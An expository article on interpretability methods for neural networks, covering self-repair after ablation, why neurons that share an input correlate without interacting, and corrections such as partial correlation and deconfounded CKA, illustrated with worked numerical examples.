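Rushing and Nanda looked for compensation after ablating single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If removing a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in later layers across several model families, but it varied widely from token to token, and some ablations improved the prediction.

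Some of it occurred in the last layer of Pythia models, where attention and the MLP are parallel. No head or MLP can respond to an ablation there, so only the final normalisation can cause the self-repair. Let S be the normalisation scale before the ablation, S′ the scale afterwards, and ΔDE the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

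Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect without any other component changing its output.

Correlation between components helps explain why the scale usually falls. If everything else in the stream adds to (10, 0) and a head writes (1, 0), removing the head reduces the stream's length from 11 to 10. If the head writes (0, 1) instead, the length falls only from 10.05 to 10. Heads that promote the correct token often write in a similar direction to other components that do so, so removing one shortens the stream and enlarges what the others contribute.

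Rushing and Nanda examined one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The normalisation scale fell on 90.66% of these tokens after resample ablation, 98.75% after mean ablation, and 100% after zero ablation. Across models and layers, they estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough guide because ratios of noisy quantities are unstable, and they had to cap each ratio between 0 and 100%.

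Much of the rest came from a small number of neurons that erased less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, on more than 40% of the tokens where one particular head mattered most, some single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest that the behaviour of name movers and their later backups has a common cause. An earlier component may write a signal that a name needs copying, and the first head to act on it may also mark the task as done. If that head is removed, the signal remains for a later head to act on. Backups began copying names when the researchers gave them the stream that the name movers normally read, which supports this idea. But previous-token and induction heads didn't seem to undergo self-repair, so the idea doesn't apply to every kind of head.

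### The assumption that no dormant route becomes active

Using an ablation to measure a component's importance assumes that the ablation doesn't activate another route to the same answer. Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu call this assumption "pathway exclusivity" in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. None of the ten interpretability papers they audited had a section stating such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They chose the papers deliberately, so the audit doesn't show how common the omission is.

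Lin and Liu use dormant "parallel circuits" to mean alternative routes in general, which may run through later layers. Components that are parallel in the stricter sense can't become active in response to one another's ablation. But ablating one can still make another more important without changing the other's output. Suppose two parallel heads each contribute 1 to z, and a later neuron's activity is the smaller of z and 1. Removing either head alone has no effect on the neuron, while removing both lowers its activity from 1 to 0. Each head therefore looks like a backup for the other, although neither changes its output when the other is removed.

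*Conditional Co-Ablation* searches for backups by ablating each head twice, once with the primary heads present and once without them, and ranking heads by how much the effect grows. The method finds heads that single ablations miss, but the growth combines all the interactions between a head and the removed set. It would flag both heads in this example, and also a later head that changes its output when the primary heads are removed. Comparing each head's output before and after the removal would distinguish these cases.

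Whether a dormant route becomes active can also depend on what replaces a component's output. A hypothetical example from the work on causal scrubbing is a model, trained with dropout, that normally relies on modules M1 and M2 but uses M3 when M2 is missing. Setting M2's output to zero activates M3, so M2 appears unnecessary. Resampling M2 gives later layers a plausible but wrong output, so the model doesn't switch to M3 and performs much worse. If M2 and M3 were parallel, the switch would have to occur in a later component that reads both outputs.

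*Every Ablation Is a Dose* measures how a direction's total effect changes with the size of the intervention. It places zero and mean ablation on one scale and marks the range that stays close to the model's normal activity. This could help distinguish compensation that occurs in normal operation from a response to an abnormal input.

### Suppressing neurons by moving the input

The methods described so far all edit a component's output and leave parallel components unchanged. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) instead changes the network's input until the chosen neurons are silent, so their neighbours change as well. The network can always produce the resulting activity from some input, so Bleher calls the method coherent counterfactual ablation.

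The method lowers the chosen neurons' activities at equal rates while moving the input as little as possible. If J contains the derivatives of those activities with respect to the input, and u is the desired change, the input moves in the direction

v = J⁺u,

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. This gives the smallest movement that produces u, or comes as close to it as possible. The procedure recalculates J along the way, because different neurons may become active or silent as the input moves.

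In the running example, let s and t be the input and add a third parallel component, c = s. When s = 2 and t = 1, the outputs are a = 3, b = 1 and c = 2. Setting a to 0 directly leaves b and c unchanged. Coherent ablation instead moves the input to s = 0.5 and t = −0.5, which makes a equal to 0, lowers c to 0.5 and leaves b at 1. The value of c changes even though a has no influence on it, and b stays the same even though its correlation with a across the dataset is 0.6. The result of coherent ablation therefore depends on how the components share the input locally, and it measures neither their direct influence on each other nor their correlation in the data. The new input isn't one of the four texts, so "coherent" means possible for the network, but not necessarily typical of its data.

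Bleher tested the method on small networks that classify points into the four quadrants of a plane. An edge from one neuron to another means that suppressing the first reliably changes the second. In a network with hand-set weights, some of the strongest edges ran both ways between a quadrant's second-layer neuron and the two first-layer neurons that detected the signs of its coordinates. Suppressing the second-layer neuron moves the input, which changes the first-layer neurons, so these edges can't be read as arrows in the network's causal graph. Only 40% of the edges in this network ran from a neuron to one that reads it directly. Standard circuit-finding methods usually kept all of these direct edges but had no counterpart for the others.

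The method also looks for larger groups, called simplices, in which suppressing several neurons together changes another. Every smaller group within a simplex must also qualify. Networks with hand-set weights had at most 23 simplices for any set of inputs from one quadrant, counting single neurons and edges, whereas trained networks had up to 365. Untrained networks with random weights had structures of similar size to the trained networks', so the higher counts don't show that training creates complex relations among neurons. In one of the two architectures, five of the twelve untrained structures were larger than the trained network's structure for the same quadrant.

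A large simplex doesn't establish an interaction either, because the test checks whether suppressing a group changes another neuron but doesn't compare that change with the effects of suppressing each member alone. The test can also miss real joint effects. In a network with hand-set weights, one neuron required two others to be active together, but the method didn't test that combination because it had found no edge between those two neurons.

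## Why neurons that do not interact are correlated

Two neurons in the same MLP layer can't influence each other, but their activities across many texts are usually correlated because both read the same residual vector. The size of the correlation depends on their read weights and on how that vector varies from text to text. Measuring it requires only a recording of the model's activity, whereas an ablation requires running the model again.

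### The covariance formula

Let x be the normalised residual vector that an MLP reads at one position. Before the nonlinearity, two neurons with input rows g₁ and g₂ and constant offsets b₁ and b₂ compute

z₁ = g₁ · x + b₁ and z₂ = g₂ · x + b₂.

Write μ for the average of x over the dataset. Subtracting each neuron's average removes the offsets and leaves g₁ · (x − μ) and g₂ · (x − μ). The covariance is the average product of these two numbers:

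Cov(z₁, z₂) = g₁ᵀ E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ] g₂ = g₁ᵀ Σ g₂.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the shared state. Its diagonal contains the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries are the covariances between coordinates. Using the same row twice gives a neuron's variance, so the correlation is

g₁ᵀ Σ g₂ / √(g₁ᵀ Σ g₁ × g₂ᵀ Σ g₂).

In the running example, the state is (s, t), and Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The read weights are (1, 1) for a and (1, −1) for b, which are orthogonal because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. But Σ times (1, −1) is (4, −1), whose dot product with (1, 1) is 3, so the covariance of a and b is 3. Both variances are 5, so the correlation is 3/5 = 0.6.

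Orthogonal weights would make a and b uncorrelated if s and t had equal variances. But s varies more, so its effect, which moves both outputs in the same direction, outweighs that of t, which moves them in opposite directions. Conversely, a neuron with read weights (1, −4) is uncorrelated with a, since their covariance is 4 − 4 = 0, although its weights are far from orthogonal to those of a.

Similar activity is therefore poor evidence of similar weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, saw many neurons that seemed to duplicate one another, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text, but found very few literal duplicates when they compared weights. They suggest that such neurons may agree on common features but differ on rarer ones. This is consistent with the formula, because a difference between two rows along directions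 in which the state seldom varies barely affects the correlation.

### A few directions with most of the variance

Suppose the stream has 4,000 dimensions and two neurons have random read weights. If the variance is spread evenly across the dimensions, the typical size (root mean square) of their correlation is about 0.016, or 1/√4,000. If a single direction holds half of the total variance and the weights are normally distributed, the typical size rises to about 0.34. The sign of the correlation depends on whether the two neurons' weights on that direction have the same sign.

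Real residual streams use their dimensions unevenly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the output of each layer in a Llama model is concentrated in around 500 to 800 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. It also found that the cosine similarities between adjacent layers' outputs on different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice that of random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

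A few unusual tokens can also make neurons that do not interact correlated. For example, if two neurons vary independently around 0 with a variance of 0.1, except that both have the value 10 on the first token of every 512-token text, their correlation is about 0.66 across all tokens and 0 when the first token is excluded.

### Nonlinearity and normalisation

The formula applies before the nonlinearity, but most studies record activity after it. If z₁ and z₂ are jointly normal with mean 0 and correlation 0.6, applying max(0, z) to each lowers the correlation to 0.53. A correlation of −0.6 weakens more, to −0.35, because the function replaces every negative value with 0. For jointly normal inputs, no function that acts on each neuron separately can increase the absolute value of the correlation.

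The result differs for other distributions. In the running example, the original correlation was also 0.6, but max(0, z) turns the four texts' pairs into (3, 1), (1, 3), (0, 0) and (0, 0), which have a correlation of 0.33. The nonlinearity can even create a correlation. Suppose one neuron reads a feature that is 2 or −2 equally often on half of all texts and 0 on the rest. Another neuron reads a second feature that is 0 on the first half and 2 or −2 equally often on the other. Their inputs are uncorrelated, but after max(0, z) their correlation is −0.33 because the two neurons are never active together.

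Gurnee and colleagues found that the inputs to most neurons in their models are roughly normally distributed. The exceptions were the neurons whose activity recurs across models. These neurons are usually silent and occasionally very active. The covariance matrix Σ is therefore a less reliable guide for the neurons that correlation studies tend to select.

Normalisation can also create correlations, since it divides every coordinate by the same number. Suppose a stream has three coordinates. The first two are always 1, and the third is 1 on half of all texts and √10 on the other half. The root mean square is 1 on the first half and 2 on the second. After division, the first two coordinates are both 1 or both 0.5, so neurons that read them are perfectly correlated, even though neither coordinate varied before. Σ already includes this effect if a researcher computes it from the normalised vector.

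### Neurons in different layers and at different positions

An earlier neuron can influence a later one as well as share causes with it. Suppose the earlier neuron outputs a = s + t and the later neuron's input is s − t + ka, where k is the virtual weight between them. The covariance between that output and that input is then 3 + 5k, where the 3 comes from the shared causes s and t, and the 5k comes from the earlier neuron's influence, since a has variance 5.

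| Virtual weight k | Correlation | Effect on the later neuron of raising a by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | +0.5 |
| −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| −1.2 | −0.60 | −1.2 |

The common cause produces all of the correlation in the first row, and in the third row the direct influence exactly cancels the effect of the common cause. Regressing the later neuron on the earlier one gives a slope of 0.6 + k, so the shared state adds 0.6 to the estimated direct influence, whatever the true value k is.

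*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* uses a cutoff of −0.1 for the similarity between adjacent layers' outputs, about three standard deviations below the average for outputs on different tokens. A similarity below the cutoff on the same token is unlikely to be due to chance. But it could arise because the later layer responds to the earlier one, or because both layers respond to the same state in opposite ways. Pairing different tokens removes both effects, so the comparison can't distinguish between them.

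Intervening on a single path can isolate one component's direct influence on another. In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues removed one layer 4 neuron's contribution from the input of a layer 5 attention head and left the head's other inputs unchanged. When the neuron was active, this reduced the head's attention to the start-of-text marker and increased the size of its output. The median head copies very little from that marker, so the neuron had been partly switching the head off by increasing its attention there.

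For neurons that read different positions, the covariance between the two residual vectors replaces Σ. This covariance can be large because topics and styles last for many tokens. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) measures it with an autocorrelation function, the average dot product between standardised activations τ tokens apart. The autocorrelation grew with depth in both synthetic and natural text. Removing features that persist across tokens lowered it significantly, while removing a variable that doesn't persist did not, which is direct evidence that the correlation came from a common cause.

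### Role-selective neurons

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, studied neurons that respond to semantic roles, such as who performs an action or when it happens. They trained four small transformers, with 0.4 to 57 million non-embedding parameters, on Wikipedia text. They recorded MLP activity on questions such as "Who took a walk?" and computed correlations between pairs of role-selective neurons, layer by layer. The average correlation was about 0.24 for neurons with the same role and 0.10 for neurons with different roles. The distributions overlapped heavily, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4. The gap tended to widen with depth, though a fitted curve explained only about half of the variation between layers.

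Griffiths and Musolesi interpret this as weak functional grouping. That claim is only about which neurons are active together, so it is compatible with a shared input. But the way they selected neurons probably inflates the gap. They first found principal components of each layer's activity, which are directions along which many neurons vary together. They then kept the components that distinguished roles and took the five neurons with the largest weights on each. A component with variance λ adds λl₁l₂ to the covariance of two neurons with weights l₁ and l₂ on it. Neurons chosen for large weights on the same component are therefore likely to be strongly correlated, positively or negatively, whatever their function.

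Griffiths and Musolesi go further in their conclusion, claiming that larger models develop "complex neuron interactions absent in smaller models". Neurons in the same layer can't interact directly, and the correlations can't show whether their effects combine in a later component. The main evidence for the claim comes from ablations, in which they removed the agent neurons, fine-tuned each model on the questions, and scored its answers to questions about agents. The score fell by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest models but rose by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two largest.

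These results show that the neurons matter differently in different models, but they don't isolate an interaction between neurons. Isolating one would require comparing the effect of removing several neurons together with the effects of removing them separately. Fine-tuning after the ablation also changes the remaining neurons' weights, so the results include the effects of that training. The largest gain, from 9.6% to 24.0%, comes from a single training run. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, which were ablated without retraining the network, removing agent neurons did less harm in larger models. The only positive change was 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

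### Networks found by independent component analysis

Neuroscientists often describe brain regions whose activity rises and falls together as a functional network. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. They treated the models' activity like a brain scan and decomposed it with independent component analysis (ICA), which represents recorded signals X as mixtures of sources S that are as independent as possible:

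X = AS.

The mixing matrix A contains each unit's weight on each source, and the units with large weights on one source form a network.

On the four texts of the running example, ICA would recover s and t, up to sign and scale. Both a and b would belong to both networks, since a = s + t and b = s − t. ICA models common causes and has no term for an effect of a on b, so the networks it finds can't be evidence that their members interact.

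The units in this study are the coordinates of each MLP's output, not neurons in the usual sense. There are 768 in each of GPT-2's 12 layers, or 9,216 in all. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of all 3,072 neurons in its layer, so the coordinates of one layer have thousands of common parents besides the residual stream. An individual coordinate also has no nonlinearity of its own that would make it a natural unit. Some coordinates may still be meaningful. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) discusses similar response patterns that recur along single stream coordinates in independently trained models, and suggests that such a coordinate's pattern might come from a few MLP neurons.

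Liu, Gao and colleagues extracted ten template networks from 100 texts of each of four kinds (news, Wikipedia, mathematics and code), then looked for similar networks in other individual texts. Their counts add up to 2,716 matches for GPT-2, 648 for Qwen2.5-3B and 19 for ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models divide functions more finely, so ten components are too few. But the evidence that the networks recur is strong only for GPT-2, the smallest model.

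The masking experiments provide stronger evidence. Masking all ten networks, which together contain less than 2% of GPT-2's units, lowered accuracy at classifying news stories from 86% to 56%. Masking a random 15% of units lowered it only to 85%. Masking a single network of 36 units reduced accuracy to 57%, while masking another of 72 units left it at 85%. Keeping 1,606 units and masking the rest preserved the original accuracy.

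A common cause undermines the description of the networks as products of neurons' interactions and cooperation. Units in different layers may influence one another, but ICA can't distinguish that influence from a shared source. The evidence that these units matter comes from masking them, which is an intervention, so a common cause doesn't undermine it. However, the random control doesn't match the masked units in output size, so some of the difference could reflect how large a change each mask makes to the stream.

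*ICA Lens* (2026) uses the same method but interprets the results more cautiously. It applies ICA separately to each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using one million residual-stream vectors at a time, as an alternative to training a dictionary of features. Under this interpretation, a component describes the shared state itself, and the coordinates do not need to interact.

### Correlations between separate models

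Neurons in two different models can't influence each other, so any reliable correlation between them must have a common cause. The covariance formula still applies if we replace Σ with the covariance between the two models' residual vectors on the same tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues used such correlations to look for neurons that recur when training starts from different random weights. They ran five copies of GPT-2 Medium on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one copy, found the most correlated neuron in each of the others. Because every copy reads the same text, even arbitrary directions in two models are somewhat correlated, so they subtracted the neuron's best correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is this difference averaged across the other copies.

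Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The figure was similar for Pythia-160M but 4.2% for GPT-2 Small. Many of these "universal" neurons had a simple interpretation, such as responding to words that begin with a particular letter or to a comma in the previous position. To test an interpretation, Gurnee and colleagues used it to group tokens and measured how much the neuron's variance fell within the groups. By this measure, the sign of s explains 80% of the variance of a in the four-text example, because the variance falls from 5 to 1 once we know the sign.

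The shared input does not undermine the claim that similar neurons recur, because the claim is that different models respond to the same text in the same way. That claim does not cover the neurons' causal role, so *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) added ablations. In five GPT-2 Small models, the share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 training steps to 5.7% after 300,000. Setting all of them to zero changed the models' predictions substantially. The paper reports that zeroing all the others, about 94% of the neurons, changed the predictions very little, which is surprising enough to need replication.

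Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to models from different families with up to 30 billion parameters. They matched two neurons if each was the other's most correlated counterpart. The number of matches grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls to about a fifth of its earlier value.

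Two controls help identify the cause. Untrained networks had few matches and no consistent trend with size. Corrupting the alignment between the two trained models' inputs also removed the trend, so neither training nor shared text is sufficient on its own to produce it.

In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) used this dependence on a common cause to test whether one model derives from another. They ran both models on the same ten texts and used ICA to extract 64 networks of stream coordinates from each. They averaged the activity within each network at every token and computed the rank correlation for each of the 4,096 cross-model pairs. The score is the highest correlation after averaging over the texts.

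| Models compared | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and its chat version | Fine-tuned | 0.95 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B | Llemma trained further from LLaMA2 on 700 billion tokens | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | Same family, different sizes | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same family, different sizes | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B | Different families | 0.38 |
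| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber | Same architecture, trained separately | 0.30 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B | Same architecture, trained separately | 0.21 |

Unrelated models should be expected to score above 0, because the shared text is a common cause in every row and taking the highest of 4,096 correlations raises the score further. In the first two rows, inherited weights are an additional common cause. The method works as a classifier if inherited weights raise the score enough beyond the effect of the shared text, as they clearly do in those rows.

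It is less certain that a high score means copied weights, because similar training data could also produce similar responses. ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3, which the paper describes as having the same architecture and differing only in part of their training data, scored 0.58. Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B, which was built from Mistral's weights, scored about the same, at 0.57.

### Hallucination neurons

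In 2025, Gao and colleagues claimed that a tiny set of "H-Neurons" predicts when a language model will make up an answer and helps cause it to do so. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They generated ten answers to each question in three datasets, labelled a question "faithful" if all ten were right and "hallucinated" if all ten were wrong, and discarded the rest.

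They then trained a classifier to predict the label from 348,160 neurons across all 34 layers. The classifier used an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight and drives most weights to exactly zero. In Gemma 3 4B, it kept 9 neurons for general trivia, 8 for biomedical questions and 4 for questions from web searches. The chance that it would rank a random hallucinated case above a random faithful one was 0.81 for trivia, 0.97 for biomedical questions and 0.63 for web searches, where guessing would give 0.5.

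When neurons are correlated, the selection made by an L1-penalized classifier is arbitrary. Suppose two neurons have identical activity h, and the best prediction is h itself. The classifier can use weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5), and the L1 penalty is 1 in each case. If the activities differ slightly, small random variations in the sample determine which neuron is selected. An L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, favors the equal split because its penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, compared with 1 for using either neuron alone.

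Cavus and colleagues found the signs of this problem in all three datasets:

- Of 22 selected neurons (10 of them for trivia, because this analysis used a repeat of the trivia run), 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in size with at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected.
- When they resampled the training data, the overlap between selections averaged 0.45 to 0.69, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. For two sets of eight, an overlap of 0.45 means that they share five.
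- At most a quarter of the selected neurons were also among the highest-ranked under an L2 penalty.

Different selections of neurons could still carry the same signal. The biomedical and web-search selections shared no neurons, yet the classifier trained on web searches scored 0.81 on biomedical questions. Its ranking transferred better than its cutoff between the two labels, which gave a balanced accuracy of only 54%.

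The shared state therefore casts doubt on whether the model produces hallucinations in the few selected neurons, but not on whether those neurons predict them. A highly correlated neuron that could replace a selected one as a predictor might be a parallel neuron that reads the same signal, or a later neuron that responds to the selected one. The correlation alone can't distinguish these cases.

The interventions give only modest support for a causal role. Setting the nine trivia neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant change. But zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, more than half as much. In the medical model, zeroing seven selected neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%, while accuracy with the random control was 50.4%. The effects would be small if parallel neurons carry the same signal,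 because the remaining neurons still carry it after the ablation. They would also be small if the selected neurons were only correlated with the cause. Cavus and colleagues propose a stricter comparison, with control neurons drawn from those most correlated with the selected ones.

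## What controls for a shared input can and cannot remove

Using correlated neurons as controls takes a shared input into account without removing its influence. Other methods try to remove that influence from the data so that researchers can attribute any remaining similarity to something else. It isn't obvious what similarity could remain among parallel components, because the shared input determines all of their activity.

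### Partial correlation

The usual statistical control is partial correlation. To control for s, a researcher fits a linear prediction of a from s and of b from s, subtracts each prediction, and correlates what is left. If r(a, b) is the ordinary correlation, the result is

[r(a, b) − r(a, s) r(b, s)] / √[(1 − r(a, s)²)(1 − r(b, s)²)].

In the running example, a = s + t and b = s − t each have a correlation of 0.894 with s, so controlling for s changes their correlation from 0.6 to (0.6 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = −1. Controlling for t instead gives +1. These are the same values we got earlier by holding s or t fixed, and neither value reflects an influence between the neurons. Controlling for both s and t gives 0/0, because no variation remains in a or b.

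Software may not report the 0/0. Recorded activations contain rounding errors, and only those errors remain after a regression on the whole residual vector. The program then divides one tiny number by another and can return a correlation of any size.

Recording neurons after the nonlinearity leaves a larger unexplained part, because a linear regression on s and t can't exactly predict max(0, a) or max(0, b). If s and t are normally distributed, the leftover parts have a correlation of 0.33. On the four texts of the example the correlation is −1, but four distinct texts and three fitted coefficients allow only 1 or −1. In both cases the leftover part of max(0, a) is half the difference between |a| and its average, so it is still a function of the shared state, and a sufficiently flexible regression would remove it too.

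A common alternative is to control for all the other recorded units and treat any remaining partial correlation as a sign of a direct link. This fails in an MLP layer because controlling for all the other neurons' inputs typically leaves no variation. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer, all reading the same 768-entry vector, so a typical neuron's input before the nonlinearity is an exact weighted sum of other neurons' inputs plus a constant. Controlling for only a few neurons can create a spurious link. For example, if a third neuron outputs s, controlling for that neuron also gives a partial correlation of −1.

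### Trial-to-trial noise in the brain

A neuron responds differently each time an animal hears the same sound, so neuroscientists can hold the stimulus fixed and still measure correlations between neurons. They distinguish signal correlation, the similarity of two neurons' average responses across stimuli, from noise correlation, the variation the neurons share across repeated trials of one stimulus. The total covariance of two neurons' responses is the covariance of their average responses across stimuli plus the average of their covariances within each stimulus.

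Suppose a and b are the average responses of two biological neurons. On each trial, the animal's arousal adds the same random amount, with variance 1, to both responses, and each neuron also has private noise with variance 1. The signal correlation is still 0.6. The noise correlation is 0.5, because the noise covariance is 1 and each neuron's noise variance is 2. In a transformer, the noise covariance and variances are all 0, because the same text always produces the same activity, apart from rounding.

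Fixing the stimulus removes one common cause but not the others. According to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), trial noise can contain shared changes in gain, arousal or brain state, as well as correlations that depend on what the neurons respond to. *Interpretation of Correlated Neural Variability from Models of Feed-Forward and Recurrent Circuits* (2017) describes recordings from mouse auditory cortex in which pairs of neurons with high noise correlations also tended to have high signal correlations. Neurons that respond to similar sounds may be connected to one another, but they may also receive noisy input from the same source, an ambiguity neuroscientists call the common-input problem.

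In *Latent Graph Learning in Generative Models of Neural Signals*, Kodama and Loparo (2025) measured how hard it is to recover connections even when the recording includes every neuron. They simulated a circuit of 300 neurons, three of which had unusually strong outgoing connections, and generated about a million spikes. They then inferred the wiring with a regression on each neuron's recent spikes and, separately, from the attention weights of a transformer trained on the spikes. The inferred connections matched the true ones only modestly, with squared correlations of 0.26 for the regression and 0.11 for the transformer.

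Kodama and Loparo then used each set of connections, true and inferred, to calculate how similar the inputs to every pair of neurons were. The squared correlations for this measure rose to 0.48 and 0.54, so both methods were better at recovering which neurons share inputs than which neuron drives which. Part of the improvement may come from errors cancelling, since the similarity of two neurons' inputs is a sum over many connections.

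Researchers could imitate repeated trials in a language model by running many paraphrases of one question and treating the differences between runs as noise. This holds only part of the shared state fixed, because the paraphrases differ in wording and all the neurons in a layer read the effects of those differences from the same stream. The resulting "noise correlation" between two neurons can therefore be positive or negative even if the neurons don't interact.

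### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Shared inputs also affect comparisons between whole networks. Neurons in two networks have no natural pairing, so the most common methods compare relations between inputs instead. For n inputs, a researcher builds an n × n table K for each network, in which each entry is the dot product of the activation vectors for two inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts each neuron's average activity first, then compares the tables by

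CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖),

where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and ‖K‖ is √⟨K, K⟩. A related method, representational similarity analysis, usually starts from distances between activation vectors and correlates the two tables.

Two photographs that are nearly identical will produce similar activity in almost any network, so two tables can agree without the networks having learned anything in common. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, correct for this with a third table, K⁰, built from the raw inputs. They replace each network's table by

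dK = K − αK⁰, with α = ⟨K⁰, K⟩ / ⟨K⁰, K⁰⟩,

and compare the corrected tables. This value of α makes the remainder as small as possible. For CKA they also remove negative eigenvalues from dK, because a table of dot products can't have any.

One demonstration compared the first layers of image-recognition networks on 20 photographs. Two networks scrambled by adding random noise to every weight had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar images had a CKA of 0.95. After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

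In a larger test, Cui and colleagues paired a network trained on one image collection with each of 50 networks trained on another, and counted how many pairs were more similar than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 pairs were more similar by corrected CKA. By ordinary CKA, either none or 28% were, depending on how the researchers made the random networks. From the fifth block onwards, no more than 4% were more similar by either version.

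The correction also helped with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer that the researchers fine-tuned separately on four languages. They expected fine-tuning on a language less like English to change the model more. The rank correlation between a language's similarity to English and the fine-tuned model's similarity to the original was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the correction. But when they used similarity between networks to predict similarity in accuracy on distorted images, the correction raised the average rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

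Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the input's effect may not be additive in deep layers, where their correction helps least. When they subtracted the previous layer's similarity table instead of the input's, detection improved in deep blocks. In a transformer, this would be closer to controlling for the state that a layer's components share. But they warn that this subtraction discards information from all earlier layers and eventually stops measuring similarity of function.

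Subtracting αK⁰ also doesn't remove everything that the input explains. We can treat a and b in the running example as two networks of one neuron each, with s and t as their input. The value of α is then 1 for both, and the tables contain entries such as these:

| Texts compared | Input | a | b | a corrected | b corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
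| 1 and 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | −5 | −9 | −1 | −4 | 4 |

The uncorrected similarity is 0.36, the square of the correlation. After the subtraction, but before negative eigenvalues are removed, the two tables are exact opposites, with a similarity of −1. The input determines every entry in both tables, so the subtraction leaves a difference in how the two neurons read it.

### Differences that come from a symmetry

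The correction is for networks that look too similar. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) describe the opposite error, in which networks that do the same job look different.

Their simplest example has four neurons that respond to a direction on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90° apart, and an offset φ rotates all four together. A linear readout can recover the stimulus perfectly for any φ, so the offset makes no difference to a task that treats all directions alike. But the similarity between the activity for stimuli at 0° and 90° is sin φ × cos φ. With φ = 0, each of these stimuli activates a different neuron and the similarity is 0. With φ = 45°, each activates two neurons, one of which they share, and the similarity is 0.5. Comparing these two arrangements on stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°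 gives a CKA of about 0.82.

Subtracting αK⁰ can't remove this difference. Rotating all the stimuli leaves K⁰ unchanged, so α is the same for every offset, and the correction subtracts the same table each time. For two offsets g and h,

dK_g − dK_h = K_g − K_h.

In the four-neuron example, α is 0.5 for every offset. The correction leaves the entry for perpendicular stimuli at sin φ × cos φ, because their input similarity is 0. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove the general result for the step before negative eigenvalues are removed, assuming that the input similarity respects the symmetry.

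They also trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Among networks with 15 active receptive fields, CKA fell steeply as the difference in offset grew (r = −0.91), while reconstruction error had no clear relation to the offset (r = 0.03). Adding neurons with the same tuning width reduces the problem, but training can bring it back, as in one simulation where 15 neurons collapsed onto four directions.

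Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth don't think this sensitivity is always a fault, since a researcher may want to know whether each neuron responds to one stimulus or to a mixture. Their experiments use geometric and image data. Text has no obvious equivalent of rotation, so we don't know how large the problem is in language models.

### What each baseline holds constant

Researchers can compare a correlation with the value expected under a reference condition, rather than subtract the effect of the shared input. The meaning of any difference between the two values depends on what the reference condition holds constant.

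| Baseline | Held constant | A difference could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Architecture and texts | Anything learned in this layer or an earlier one |
| Random read weights | The trained shared state | The neurons' learned read weights |
| Prediction from read weights and state covariance | Read weights and covariance | Features of the state's distribution that the covariance misses |
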